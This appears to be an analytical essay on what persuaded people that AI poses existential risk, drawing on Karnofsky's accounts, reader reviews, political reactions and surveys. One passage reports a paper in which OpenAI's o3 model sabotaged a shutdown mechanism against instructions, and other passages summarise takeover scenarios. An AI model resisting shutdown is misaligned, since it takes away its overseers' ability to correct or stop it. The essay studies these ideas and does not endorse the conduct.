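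So Karnofsky credits the book without claiming that its reasoning persuaded him. He already knew most of that reasoning, and was influenced more by how experts responded once the book had put the argument clearly in front of them. *Superintelligence* did change his mind, but that isn't evidence for the power of Bostrom's arguments.

Progress in AI also helped change his mind. He had assumed that programmers could see how an advanced system reached its answers and could easily make it a tool. Deep learning made the first assumption doubtful. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what its actions achieve, suggested that an agent might be much easier to build than a tool.

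### Checking the explanation against the record

His earlier writing supports most of his 2016 account. He says he had always thought the subject deserved more attention, and his 2010 post confirms it. He also says he had felt unqualified to judge, and his 2012 critique gives that as the reason he had long stayed out of the detailed arguments. The best evidence is his 2012 list of things that might change his mind. The list included endorsements, and in 2016 he reported that endorsements largely had changed it, so he could not have invented that explanation afterwards to look consistent. However, the endorsements were of Bostrom's book, not of the institute.

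Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser both answered the critique for the institute in 2012, and Karnofsky responded to them in the comments, but he doesn't list their replies among his reasons for changing his mind. He does say that the institute improved its operations, which he had also criticized.

The theory about silent experts is harder to confirm. In 2012 he cited the lack of endorsements as one reason to doubt the institute's competence, and wrote that good arguments should have won it more support. That was a criticism of the institute, whereas in 2016 he remembered thinking that computer scientists had strong arguments of their own. He could easily have believed both, and may have thought it unwise to base a critique on arguments he had never heard.

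The "dramatic" update also looks less sudden given what Karnofsky said in June 2014, about a month before the book went on sale. He was trying to work out why so few people were doing anything about AI risk. His guess was "lack of action despite a reasonable possibility that action would be helpful now", and he hoped to make AI a priority if he was right. He might therefore have reached the same decision without *Superintelligence*, though perhaps later and with less confidence.

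In the 2016 document, he clearly exaggerates the change when he writes that he went from seeing AI risk as "a strange obsession of the community" to seeing it as a genuine early insight. In 2010 he had thought it a shame that people laughed at the subject. He had doubted the people working on it and their plans far more than the importance of the topic, as he says elsewhere in the document.

Karnofsky says his friends may have influenced him, but calls this a relatively minor factor. One of his housemates in 2016 was Nick Beckstead, a colleague who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. Beckstead had written the first comment on the 2010 post, arguing that donors could reduce existential risk, and had read a draft of the 2012 critique. Karnofsky would have trouble knowing how much six years of conversation with one person had affected him.

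### A shorter story in 2021

By the time of the 2021 series, his list of influences had changed again:

| Date | Texts | Conversations | Research for his organisation | Progress in AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | LessWrong and Overcoming Bias, including most of the Sequences | Vassar, Tallinn, other supporters of the institute, and sceptics | None on AI | Ordinary software, which he took as a sign that AI would be a tool |
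| 2016 | *Superintelligence*, mostly because of how people received it | AI researchers, and members of EA such as Carl Shulman | A 2015 review of the field | Deep learning and reinforcement learning |
| 2021 | Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's work in general | Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano | Reports by Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson, Carlsmith and others | No separate credit, though his forecasts use the falling cost of computing |

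In 2021 Karnofsky wrote that over the previous few years he had become convinced that humanity faces "huge risks and opportunities this century", and he thanked the effective altruism community and the research at Open Philanthropy. He had already written of "enormous risks and upsides" eleven years earlier, so the new part was "this century". In 2012 he had said it wasn't clear whether advanced AI was close enough to matter, and according to the 2016 document he significantly changed his mind about this during 2015.

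The research therefore can't be the only reason for his belief, and he more or less says so in the 2021 interview. His team had been making large decisions based on informal conversations and shared documents, which felt "very unhealthy" to him. Open Philanthropy started the research to write down what the team already believed, so that sceptics could criticise it. The reports came after his basic conviction, but they did shape his forecasts, in which biological anchors was the main factor.

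In the same interview, he tells a different story about how he got from malaria nets to AI. He says he kept asking whether he could help more people, which led him to animals, then to future people, and then to digital people. This story explains well how the causes fit together, but it doesn't explain well when he changed his mind, because he already valued future generations in 2010 and had heard about AI risk in the year he founded GiveWell. In 2016 he attributed the delay to his opinion of experts and his distrust of untested ideas, but he leaves both out of this version. He was answering people who wanted to focus on the real world, so he may have chosen the version that would help them most.

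None of these accounts is false, but each is shorter and neater than the one before. Someone who knew only the 2021 interview would think that Karnofsky's moral views had changed, and someone who knew only the series introduction would think that commissioned research had convinced him. The 2016 document was written closer to the events and includes unflattering reasons, such as his having trusted experts who turned out to have no view.

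The series also shows what he learned from that mistake. In 2016 he concluded that no academic field could settle whether AI is dangerous. In the Cold Takes roadmap, he tells readers that no field of experts studies his claims, but that this is no reason to ignore them. Earlier, he would have treated the lack of experts as evidence against the claims. He also seems to have remembered his complaint about arguments that would sound good whatever the facts were. Much of the series depends on growth rates and the cost of computing, which could have turned out differently.

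### A listener who became an alignment researcher

Few readers have written in detail about how the series changed their minds. The clearest account is a short review posted under the LessWrong copy of Karnofsky's introduction. The reviewer had thought AI was a long way off and would have a moderate impact compared with other technologies. The series "basically swayed" them to think AI would probably transform the world within the next few decades. They then decided to become an AI alignment researcher, partly because of the posts.

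This is a better account than most, despite its length. The reviewer says what they believed before and after reading the series, and both beliefs are about speed and scale, the subject of the series. They don't say which part of the argument persuaded them, or why they chose to work on alignment. A belief that AI will soon transform the world could equally lead someone to start an AI company. They call the series one of the first and most compelling things they read on AI risk, so other texts may have convinced them of the danger.

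The reviewer discovered the series through Karnofsky's appearance on Ezra Klein's podcast, before they read LessWrong. They don't say whether they already belonged to effective altruism, but they evidently didn't find the series through the rationalist community, which makes pressure from a group of believers a less likely explanation. However, Klein's warm introduction could reasonably have made a listener take the argument more seriously. In The New York Times' *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky*, he described Karnofsky as a practical man who gives away real money and whose analysis stays grounded even when it reaches very strange conclusions.

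The reviewer guessed that the series must have influenced others too, given the size of Klein's audience. It probably did, but we can't tell from one convert how many others there were. The other praise on the same page comes from Ruby, a LessWrong moderator, who thought the series might be the most compelling case yet written that we live in an exceptionally important time. Ruby doesn't claim to have changed their mind, and a moderator there would already have known many of the arguments.

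## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and AI 2027: accounts written soon after reading

Readers of the two best-known texts of 2025 often describe their reactions more specifically than readers of Karnofsky's series do, and some wrote them down almost as soon as they finished. Writing so soon made them less likely to forget what they used to think, but left little time to find out whether their new view would last.

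### A claim without a date and a story with one

Yudkowsky and Soares base the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on how companies make AI. A modern language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, which a process called gradient descent adjusts repeatedly until the model performs well. Nobody writes its behaviour line by line, which is why they describe AIs as grown rather than crafted. They compare training to evolution, which gave humans a taste for sweetness because sweet foods supplied energy. Humans then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet without supplying energy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would likewise end up with preferences that its makers did not choose and could not predict.

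A superintelligent AI acting on those preferences might kill people to stop them interfering, or make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect. Engineers can correct an AI while it is weak, but their methods have to keep working once it is strong enough to kill everyone. They get only one attempt at this. Nobody knows where that threshold is, so a company could cross it by accident. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international treaty to stop the research, backed by military force if necessary.

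In Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier observes that roughly the first two-thirds of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tell a story that Yudkowsky and others had worked out mostly between 2005 and 2008. The book is meant to bring that story to a new audience, the public. Scott Alexander explains in his *Book Review* that MIRI thinks the public is sick of cautious messages and might respond to a clear and unambivalent one.

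*AI 2027* describes a specific, dated path to disaster. Companies build AIs that are extremely good at writing code, then use them to speed up AI research until they reach superintelligence. One of its writers told Lawfare about the scenario's two endings. In the first, people discover that the AIs have the wrong goals only after putting them in charge of everything. In the second, the developers solve that problem, and a committee of company executives and government officials, including the president, ends up controlling the AIs. A reader frightened mainly by the second ending is worried more about a few people having too much power than about losing control to machines.

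A review of *AI 2027* in Inference Magazine recommends reading it both as a step-by-step forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to persuade. The forecast is more fragile, because when its co-creator moved his dates back, readers persuaded mainly by the dates had a reason to worry less. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been taken in. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives no date for its claim, so revised dates can't discredit it, but the claim is also harder to check.

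*AI 2027* made no recommendations. In July 2026 Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, and five others published a new essay proposing that governments delay superintelligence until 2040, partly through a slowdown that the United States and China could verify, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

### A financial writer who had started to have doubts

Guyer (2026), in *The Neglected Read #4*, calls *If Anyone Builds It* the book that made him take the risk of superintelligence seriously. He writes for an asset management firm and says that for years he said only positive things about AI, such as that it would raise productivity and make investors a lot of money. Then he began to wonder "at what cost?" He looked for experts who approached AI from an ethical angle, and this book seemed to fit.

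His doubt came before the book and led him to choose it. The book therefore seems partly to have confirmed what he already suspected, though wondering about a technology's downsides is very different from thinking that it could kill everyone. His account is easier to check than most, because his articles for the firm should show whether he had been so positive.

The idea that affected Guyer most was that companies grow AIs. He admits that he has "no idea" what this looks like in practice, although the book spends several pages on it, and he takes comfort that engineers don't fully understand it either. He returns throughout to a 2023 television interview in which Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, discussed a program that had supposedly taught itself Bengali, and he takes the story at face value. He can restate the book's conclusion and its main reason, but the Bengali story, which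 predates the book by two years, may have helped persuade him.

### The founder of an AI lab who rejects the ban

The founder of the AI lab Lossfunk wrote Inverted Passion's *Human behavior is an intuition-pump for AI risk* when he had just finished *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He says he needs to know whether his own work is leading to a bad outcome for humanity. He had been uncertain whether AI could threaten human existence, but now he puts the probability of doom above zero, though he won't give a number.

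He seems to mean that he now considers the danger real enough to plan for. Taken literally, his statement describes hardly any change, since anyone unsure whether something can happen already gives it some chance. He had been looking for a plausible path to extinction, like the one from nuclear war through ruined harvests to mass starvation, and he thought the book supplied one.

He also says he used to think that a more intelligent being would choose more rational goals, but he now accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. His explanation starts with a thermostat, which tends to bring a room to a set temperature whether or not anyone calls that "wanting". He argues that training can similarly make a machine tend towards almost any result. When a reader can say which objection he had and what removed it, that is about the best evidence a written account can offer that an argument changed his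 mind.

He did not accept the rest of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to seize power suddenly, without useful warnings, so they want AI development to stop now. He expects a series of increasingly independent systems before superintelligence, and thinks researchers could learn from how those behave. He is most uncertain whether training produces drives such as self-preservation at a scale anyone will reach soon. He would rather speed up research on that question than ban AI research. A ban would presumably also close his lab, so readers have a reason to check his argument carefully.

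The book gave him the general argument, but other works influenced him too. He also recommends *AI 2027*, whose short timelines shocked him. A paper reporting that OpenAI's o3 model had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, despite instructions to allow the shutdown, "made me sit up". The experiment seemed to show an early case of what the book describes. He doesn't say how much each of the three contributed to his view.

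### A better way to write prompts

Amanda Caswell tests AI products for a living. In her Tom's Guide article *I read the world's most terrifying AI book*, she says the book made her think about AI "a lot differently", although it did not convince her that every worst case would come true. She found it so heavy that she began reading it in smaller pieces.

The idea that stayed with her was that an AI can be dangerous by pursuing the wrong goal very well. She applied it to chatbots, which often give polished answers that miss what she meant. She now decides on the goal and format herself, says what she doesn't want, and asks the chatbot to explain any answer that sounds too smooth.

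Caswell understood one of the book's central points and used it to get better work out of ChatGPT. If she were surveyed on whether the book had changed how she thinks about AI, she could truthfully say yes, and anyone counting the people it convinced of AI risk might wrongly include her.

### Two reviewers who say they were not persuaded

A reviewer called dvd, with a background in social science and national security, wrote *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* after seeing LessWrong users wonder how outsiders were taking the book. The review lists dvd's views before and after reading. Before reading, dvd thought extinction by AI was far-fetched, a risk for a few experts to study, like asteroid strikes. The idea also seemed suspiciously convenient for AI executives, because it made their products sound powerful and drew attention away from existing harms.

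After reading the book, dvd was "really just not sure". It increased dvd's worry but, dvd wrote, it "definitely did not convince me". The worry grew partly because of the argument that nobody knows where the threshold for superintelligence lies, which made reckless companies a more believable threat than somebody deliberately building a paperclip machine. It also grew because Yudkowsky and Soares were evidently sincere and wanted something that would cost technology companies money. This second reason is about the people making the argument, but it was a sensible response to dvd's particular suspicion.

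The review is even clearer about where the argument failed. dvd first asked why an AI with unpredictable desires should reliably want to survive, and couldn't find an argument for this anywhere in the book. Commenters gave the usual answer that survival helps with almost any goal, as in Russell's example of the coffee robot. The Lossfunk founder could explain this after reading the same book, so two attentive readers can take different arguments from it.

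Secondly, dvd doubted that an AI with many goals would pursue any of them without limit. Dvd would happily exterminate the mosquitoes in the back yard but does not spray because that would also kill the fireflies. A superintelligence might face similar trade-offs. Thirdly, dvd thought there could be a long period in which an AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose. Inferior forces sometimes win wars, and an AI might attack too early, before its makers could retrain it. One commenter replied that people would still have to deal with a stronger AI later. Dvd thought surviving such an attack might finally create the political will to stop. Dvd compared the proposed treaty to asking a homeowners' association to condemn a war between drug cartels.

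Another commenter then asked whether the book had convinced dvd that there was at least a 5 to 10 per cent chance that literally everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence in the next 20 years. Dvd declined to put a number on that, but accepted at least a 10 per cent chance of something very bad, such as more than half of all people dying or suffering severely. Dvd would instantly press a magic pause button if it had no side effects.

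Few people would guess this from the words "did not convince me". Dvd was judging the book by its title's claim that everyone dies, while the commenter was asking about a much lower chance that would still justify drastic action.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, by a Spanish reader inspired by dvd's post, shows the same problem even more clearly. The reviewer finishes the book "not persuaded", because the dangers seemed to pile up too conveniently and Yudkowsky and Soares appealed to experts who agreed with them while dismissing the field as naive. But the reviewer also takes the risk more seriously than before, and suggests an estimate of about one in five, which would require strong countermeasures. That is four times the one in twenty that Carlsmith called disturbing.

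### What a prompt review preserves

A review written soon after reading still can't fully record what the reader believed beforehand. Dvd listed earlier views after finishing the book, when the arguments were fresh and some of those views already looked mistaken. Serious misremembering is less likely after such a short delay than in Wise's account eleven years later, but a note written before opening the book would have been better. The Spanish reader's chapter notes are closer to that, since they include some objections raised along the way.

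Writing an account promptly also doesn't correct for who chose to read the book. Dvd read Alexander's blog and picked up the book because of his review. The Spanish reader had attended online training run by a rationalist organisation and felt drawn to the community, though not to what looked like its obsession with an AI apocalypse. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is by a reader who came to the book because of a 2023 statement in which AI researchers warned of extinction. That reader expected a clear explanation of why the experts were so concerned, and was disappointed.

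The ratings on Goodreads come from a wider range of readers, though still only from people who picked up the book. By late December 2025 about 3,170 people had rated it. Three-quarters gave it four or five stars and about 8 per cent gave it one or two. Most of them liked the book, but the ratings don't show whether it convinced them. The economist Jason Furman wrote that he really enjoyed it and was "not at all convinced". He doubted that one AI would get so far ahead within months that people would have no other AIs to help them respond. A man who had worked in AI for three decades objected that the case relied entirely on fictional stories. Another reader gave the book five stars, called it a nightmare and concluded that even a 2 per cent chance that it was right justified more safety research.

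One reviewer read all of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the day it came out and told people who already believed in the danger to buy copies for their friends and family. The review was written very soon after reading, but the reviewer had been looking forward to the book and gives no sign of having needed convincing.

An account written soon after reading also can't show whether the feeling lasts. Someone may be frightened for a week and then go back to normal, as Tobes did after hearing a friend's reassuring estimate. The feeling can also grow, as it did for Bengio, whose response to *Human Compatible* became much stronger three years later. The most useful thing these readers could do now is answer the same questions again.

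### What worried officials say convinced them

Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read *AI 2027*, which Douthat had earlier introduced on Interesting Times as "a dramatic forecast". "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on," Vance said, as quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*. He did not say that it had changed his mind. The response argues that people mostly took the scenario as a warning about competition with China, and cites Vance's interview as an example, though other readers were encouraged that he was willing to discuss a pause at all.

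Vance's concern grew in 2026 after a White House briefing on Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find flaws in well-defended software, according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs*. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026) reports that he and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about AI security a week before Anthropic released the model. *AI 2027* may have prepared him to take the briefing seriously, but that is a guess. The calls were about hacking, which someone can fear without expecting humanity to lose control of AI.

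Mythos has come up in Congress as well. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, an article posted by Rep. Min's office, describes many members as worried about what companies like Anthropic had disclosed. Senator Bernie Sanders has relied more on experts' warnings. Kashmir Reader's *Bernie Sanders quotes world's biggest AI scientists to warn everyone on AI* (2026) reports that he cited Hinton, Bengio and a 2023 warning letter. In September he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence, arguing that company leaders acknowledged losing control of their technology. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its Astra model the same day.

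Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, warned in a thread that superhuman systems could cause human extinction by the end of the decade. Senator Ted Cruz said he had read the whole thread and called AI a "catastrophic risk", according to AInauten's *Lawmakers blast AI companies after researcher warns of human extinction by 2030*. The thread was also news, and who wrote it probably mattered as much as what it said.

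People inside AI companies had been worried for longer. One commenter on dvd's review, who worked at a leading AI lab, said that people who knew more about the technology generally became more worried. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Politicians also have reasons to mention events rather than books. Voters can see a new model or a resignation in the news, but few will have read a particular book. A politician who is asked why they are speaking up now will also naturally name something recent, even if they learned the argument years ago.

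The clearest official endorsement of either text comes from Congressman Brad Sherman, who held up *If Anyone Builds It* at a hearing and recommended it. Rep. Sherman's office, in *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, says that the book's title summarises the risk and that Soares was consulted on the bill. But Sherman had already called engineered intelligence a more explosive issue than the spread of nuclear weapons in a 2007 speech, so the book seems to have given him a memorable title for a fear he had held for at least 18 years. His bill would fund research into preventing AI from becoming self-aware and forming its own ambitions, but it would not halt AI development, and the book's argument doesn't depend on self-awareness.

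## What surveys say about texts, people and organisations

Most of the accounts so far come from people explaining what a book did for them, so books were bound to feature heavily. Surveys can reach people who would never write such an account, and can let them credit a parent, a job or a conversation instead. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky helped to run, carried out an unusually detailed survey in late 2020. It was meant to improve decisions about grants, according to Rose in *Introduction & Takeaways*, so it covered organisations and events as well as books.

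### How the survey counted credit

Open Philanthropy asked advisers in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity to recommend people whose careers looked especially valuable. The rough test was whether an adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person in the field. The foundation invited 242 people to take the survey and offered each $200, and 217 completed it. Many worked on risks from AI or planned to, while others were interested in pandemics or in building the effective altruism community.

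The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since they became teenagers that had raised their expected positive impact on the world above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, such as their siblings or classmates. They then picked the most important items, usually four each, for a total of 867 answers. Later they rated how much each item on a list of 34 organisations, written works and discussion platforms had helped or hindered them, and chose the three that had helped most.

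An item gained 1 point for each rating of "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", and lost points on the same scale for hindrances. A book that slightly helped twenty people would score 20, the same as a book that helped two people a lot. If the top rating were worth 5 points, the second book would score only 10. The ranking therefore depends partly on how many "slightly helped" ratings equal one "helped a lot", and no number is obviously correct.

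Rose, who did the analysis, had to judge which item each open answer referred to. When an answer named two authors, each got half a listing. Rose usually split credit for career coaching from 80,000 Hours evenly between the organisation and the coach.

### How much of it went to books

Among the 34 items, respondents gave organisations 60 to 70 per cent of the credit, depending on the measure. Books, essays and other content received 20 to 30 per cent, and local groups and forums 10 to 20 per cent. The seven items that did well on most measures were Bostrom's works, Yudkowsky's works, the philosopher Peter Singer's works, 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

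The list did not include friends, partners or colleagues, but respondents could name them in the open questions. When Rose included specific people, organisations received roughly 40 per cent of the credit, people 30 per cent, written works 15 per cent, and groups and forums 10 per cent.

Those percentages cover only the answers that named a particular person or one of the 34 items, about 38 per cent of the 867 answers. The rest included medical school, supportive families and a generally altruistic mindset. Texts on the list made up 15 per cent of the answers in that 38 per cent, or about 6 per cent of all answers. The share for all reading was probably a little higher, because the list omitted some works that mattered to a few respondents, such as the blog Wait But Why.

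The survey asked about impact rather than belief, so this does not show that texts rarely convince people of AI risk. OpenAI, for example, scored well on some measures because its employees credited it with increasing their impact, which an employer can do even for someone who has long believed in AI risk. Respondents may also rate a book that changed their mind as less important to their impact than the organisation where they have worked since. Some respondents also worked on pandemics, and could have credited Bostrom for his writing on other catastrophes.

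Rose describes the results as "primarily data about success stories". Someone put off entirely by *Superintelligence* would not have been on an adviser's list. The survey did reach some people with mixed feelings, and they rated items associated with the rationalist community negatively more often than other items. If people who stayed in the field had complaints about those items, others may well have left because of them.

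The timing probably favoured Bostrom too. Rose thinks most of the influences took effect between 2015 and 2018, when *Superintelligence* was fairly new and neither Karnofsky's series nor ChatGPT existed.

### Asking with and without a list

Open Philanthropy came first or second when respondents saw it on the list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they named influences unaided. Rose recommends mostly ignoring its score, since respondents knew who would read their answers and may have been crediting it with funding other items. The list also affected the ranking of local effective altruism groups, which don't raise these concerns. They came first, or tied for first, in the open answers, but fourth or seventh when respondents worked from the list.

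Rose also looked closely at 50 respondents. About a fifth named an organisation, text or platform among their most important factors, but later in the survey gave a higher rank to one they had not mentioned. They may have ranked the items by how much they liked them, which is an easier question. The list could also have reminded them of something important they had forgotten, so the earlier answer was not necessarily the better one.

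Many accounts of AI risk begin with a similar prompt, and people who are asked for a book will usually name one. For example, LessWrong users who discussed the one thing they had read that most affected their lives could hardly answer with a conversation.

### The friend who recommends the book

Respondents also described how they first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as rationalism or Bostrom's work on existential risk. In Open Philanthropy's data, a personal contact, such as a friend, partner or relative, played some part in 79 of the 217 cases (36 per cent).

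Rose counted the personal contact as the source in only about 26 per cent of cases. The contact had to contribute a lot to the experience, and recommending the Sequences was not enough. If a friend casually mentioned *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and the respondent loved it and ended up on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel. Because of this rule, Rose did not credit the personal contact in about 20 cases.

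In a footnote, Rose says the intuition behind the rule is that anyone could have recommended the novel, but no other book could have taken its place. Rose admits that the survey was not otherwise meant to measure whether an influence was replaceable, so the distinction may be "ill-advised and inconsistent".

The intuition can also be wrong. Many people could have recommended the novel, but perhaps only the friend would have. If the respondent would never have opened the novel without the friend, and the friend could not have persuaded them without the novel, then removing either one would have prevented the change. Each therefore deserves full counterfactual credit, and the two shares add up to 200 per cent. A survey that divides 100 per cent between them has to choose the proportions by some other rule, and any rule will look arbitrary in some cases.

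Ranking sources by name also understates the influence of friends, because people persuaded by friends may nearly all name different ones, while everyone persuaded by *Superintelligence* names the same book. No single person introduced more than two of the 217 respondents to these ideas. The same few titles would therefore recur in accounts of AI risk even if friends had persuaded more people.

Surveys can similarly credit one text for ideas that came from another. Some respondents first came across these ideas through Wait But Why, whose post on superintelligence drew on the work of Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Rose recorded those cases under the blog.

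Bostrom's works introduced fewer respondents to the subject than classes at school or university did, and only about 4 per cent mentioned classes. Yet his works were among the strongest influences overall. Hyvärinen's three practitioners had not first heard of AI safety from *Superintelligence* either. The book seems to have mattered mostly to people who had already heard of the subject from someone else. They might already have been curious or had friends who were worried, and the survey did not ask what they believed about AI when they opened the book.

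### The 2023 follow-up

The foundation ran a similar survey in 2023. Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* reports some of the answers from 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Without being given a list to choose from, they named the four influences that mattered most to their current careers.

| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
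|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective Altruism Global and related conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Cold Takes (Karnofsky's blog) | 5 | 2% |

Russell doesn't appear in the published list, which includes only items that at least five people named. *Human Compatible* may have made AI risk more respectable even if few people remember it as a turning point in their careers.

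It is hard to tell from comparing the surveys whether Bostrom had lost influence since 2020. The open answers in the earlier survey varied so much that an item could come third with fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents naming it. A reader convinced by *Superintelligence* could also have filled all four places with the university group, conference, fellowship and employer that came afterwards.

Asya also gives short histories of several people in the field, most of them summaries that the chatbot Claude wrote from their own accounts. Someone unnamed in the summary gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* during his first week of university in 2015. He then studied machine learning to prepare for AI safety work, and now runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Adam Kaufman, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had known from an early age that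 superintelligence would be scary, but didn't expect it in his lifetime. He joined a reading group at Harvard, thought the people were extremely cool, and became more convinced as language models improved. A survey could easily have recorded only "university group" for him, leaving out his earlier belief and the progress in language models.

Asya's team funds many of the things respondents named. In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents included in their top four a programme or organisation that the team was funding, and Asya uses this figure to encourage more people to do such work. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites what appears to be the same result as evidence that the field would have grown much less without these projects. But 80,000 Hours was the second most common answer and receives money from the same funder, so its citation adds no independent support.

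The 60 per cent figure also can't show how many people would otherwise have stayed out of the field. One person Asya quotes credits a grant and a fellowship with jumpstarting their career, but says they "probably would've eventually found" their way "into AI governance work regardless". That person could truthfully have listed both the grant and the fellowship.

One survey is closer to the question of what convinces people. In a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the organiser of a series of AI safety events mentions having asked 70 people about arguments for AI risk, "basically, 'what converted you'", and offers to share the results privately.

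### Whether knowing the argument makes experts worry

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts how well they knew particular AI safety concepts and how worried they were. If the texts convince people by argument, experts who know the argument should be more worried than those who don't.

Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence, the concept Russell had illustrated with the coffee robot, tended to agree less that people overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, but the link was weak. The correlation was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Knowledge of the concept therefore accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the answers.

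The difference was larger for scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that become more capable than people. 15 per cent of those who knew the concept well agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

Most of the experts knew little about these ideas. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21 per cent is actually the share who claimed to know it at least fairly well. Another 63 per cent had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Field suggests that scepticism may therefore come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

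Worry could also lead to knowledge, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. A person's job can produce both. About 9 per cent of Field's respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study. They need the vocabulary for their work, and many presumably chose that work because they were worried.

A small group of this kind can create a correlation by itself. For example, a survey might include 90 ordinary experts, of whom 20 know a concept and 70 do not. Half of each group thinks people overstate the risks, so knowing the concept makes no difference. If the survey also includes 10 safety researchers who all know the concept and take the risks seriously, the share of sceptics among those who know it falls from 50 to 33 per cent, although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

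The people who ignored the survey could have distorted the result in the opposite direction. Field emailed 1,090 people, and about a tenth answered. Experts who had never heard of AI safety and didn't care about it had little reason to reply, and their absence would make the link between knowledge and concern look weaker than it is.

An older and larger survey has the same problem. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, machine learning researchers who answered AI Impacts in 2022 took existential risk more seriously if they had thought more about advanced AI. But researchers early in their careers and those who had gone to university in North America were also more concerned. These differences may have more to do with the researchers' age and the people around them than with anything they had read.

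People can know the argument without accepting it. LeCun debated the coffee robot with Russell in public and remained unworried. People may also accept the conclusion without knowing the argument. Just over half of Field's respondents thought that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while nearly two-thirds knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, so some must have believed the conclusion without knowing the usual name for the argument. They could have picked it up from a film or a news story, or worked it out for themselves.

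## What happens when people are assigned something to read

Field's survey could not show whether reading about AI safety makes experts more worried or worried experts are more likely to read about it. A researcher can find out by randomly assigning half of a group to read an essay on AI risk and the other half to read an essay on something else. Both halves should start out about equally anxious, curious and fond of science fiction, so if the first half ends up clearly more worried, the essay is the likely reason.

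People who credit a book with convincing them can't observe what they would have believed without it. An experiment can compare people who were assigned a text with people who weren't, and it also counts readers whom the text bored or annoyed, if they answer the questions afterwards. But researchers can't get thousands of people to read several hundred essays, as they can with one essay, and people may respond differently to a text they chose for themselves.

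### Five essays and a date of birth

Scott Alexander tried this in 2016 on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, and reported the outcome in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*. More than 3,600 people took part at the start. The last digit of their date of birth determined what they read:

- 0 or 1: Wait But Why's article on the road to superintelligence
- 2 or 3: a draft of Alexander's own list of questions and answers about superintelligence
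- 4 or 5: Lyle Cantor's "Russell, Bostrom, and the Risk of AI"
- 6 or 7: Michael Cohen's essay on extinction risk from AI
- 8 or 9: Sean Carroll's "Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation", which has nothing to do with AI risk and served as the control

Alexander removed anything that identified the writers, and two-thirds of readers had no idea who had written their essay. About 70 per cent of readers finished the essay, and another 22 per cent got at least halfway.

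His main question, chosen beforehand, was how concerned people were about AI risk overall, on a scale from 1 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.5 points. People who had read about AI ended up more concerned than those who had read Carroll, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. The differences among the four AI essays were small enough that they could be due to chance.

An average rise of half a point could mean that everyone became slightly more worried, or that one reader in ten rose by five points and nobody else changed. In the second case, a few hundred people could truthfully write that an essay had changed their mind. Alexander mentions readers who rose by 3 points or more, so some did change their views a lot. The small average effect is therefore consistent with the dramatic accounts, although it suggests that readers who change that much are a minority.

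Alexander also asked about separate steps in the argument, again on a scale from 1 to 10:

| How likely is it that... | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| people will invent human-level AI before 2100? | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within 30 years? | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| human-level AI will become superintelligent within a year? | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| a superintelligent AI would turn hostile to humanity? | 6.4 | 6.8 |
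| a hostile superintelligence would defeat humans? | 6.8 | 7.1 |

The essays emphasised different steps in the argument, so if readers followed the reasoning closely, their answers should have risen more on some questions than on others, depending on the essay. Alexander saw little sign of this. He wondered whether people who became more worried in general had then raised their answers to every question, but the data were too noisy to tell. If they had, many readers came away thinking the danger was real rather than with a new belief about a particular step.

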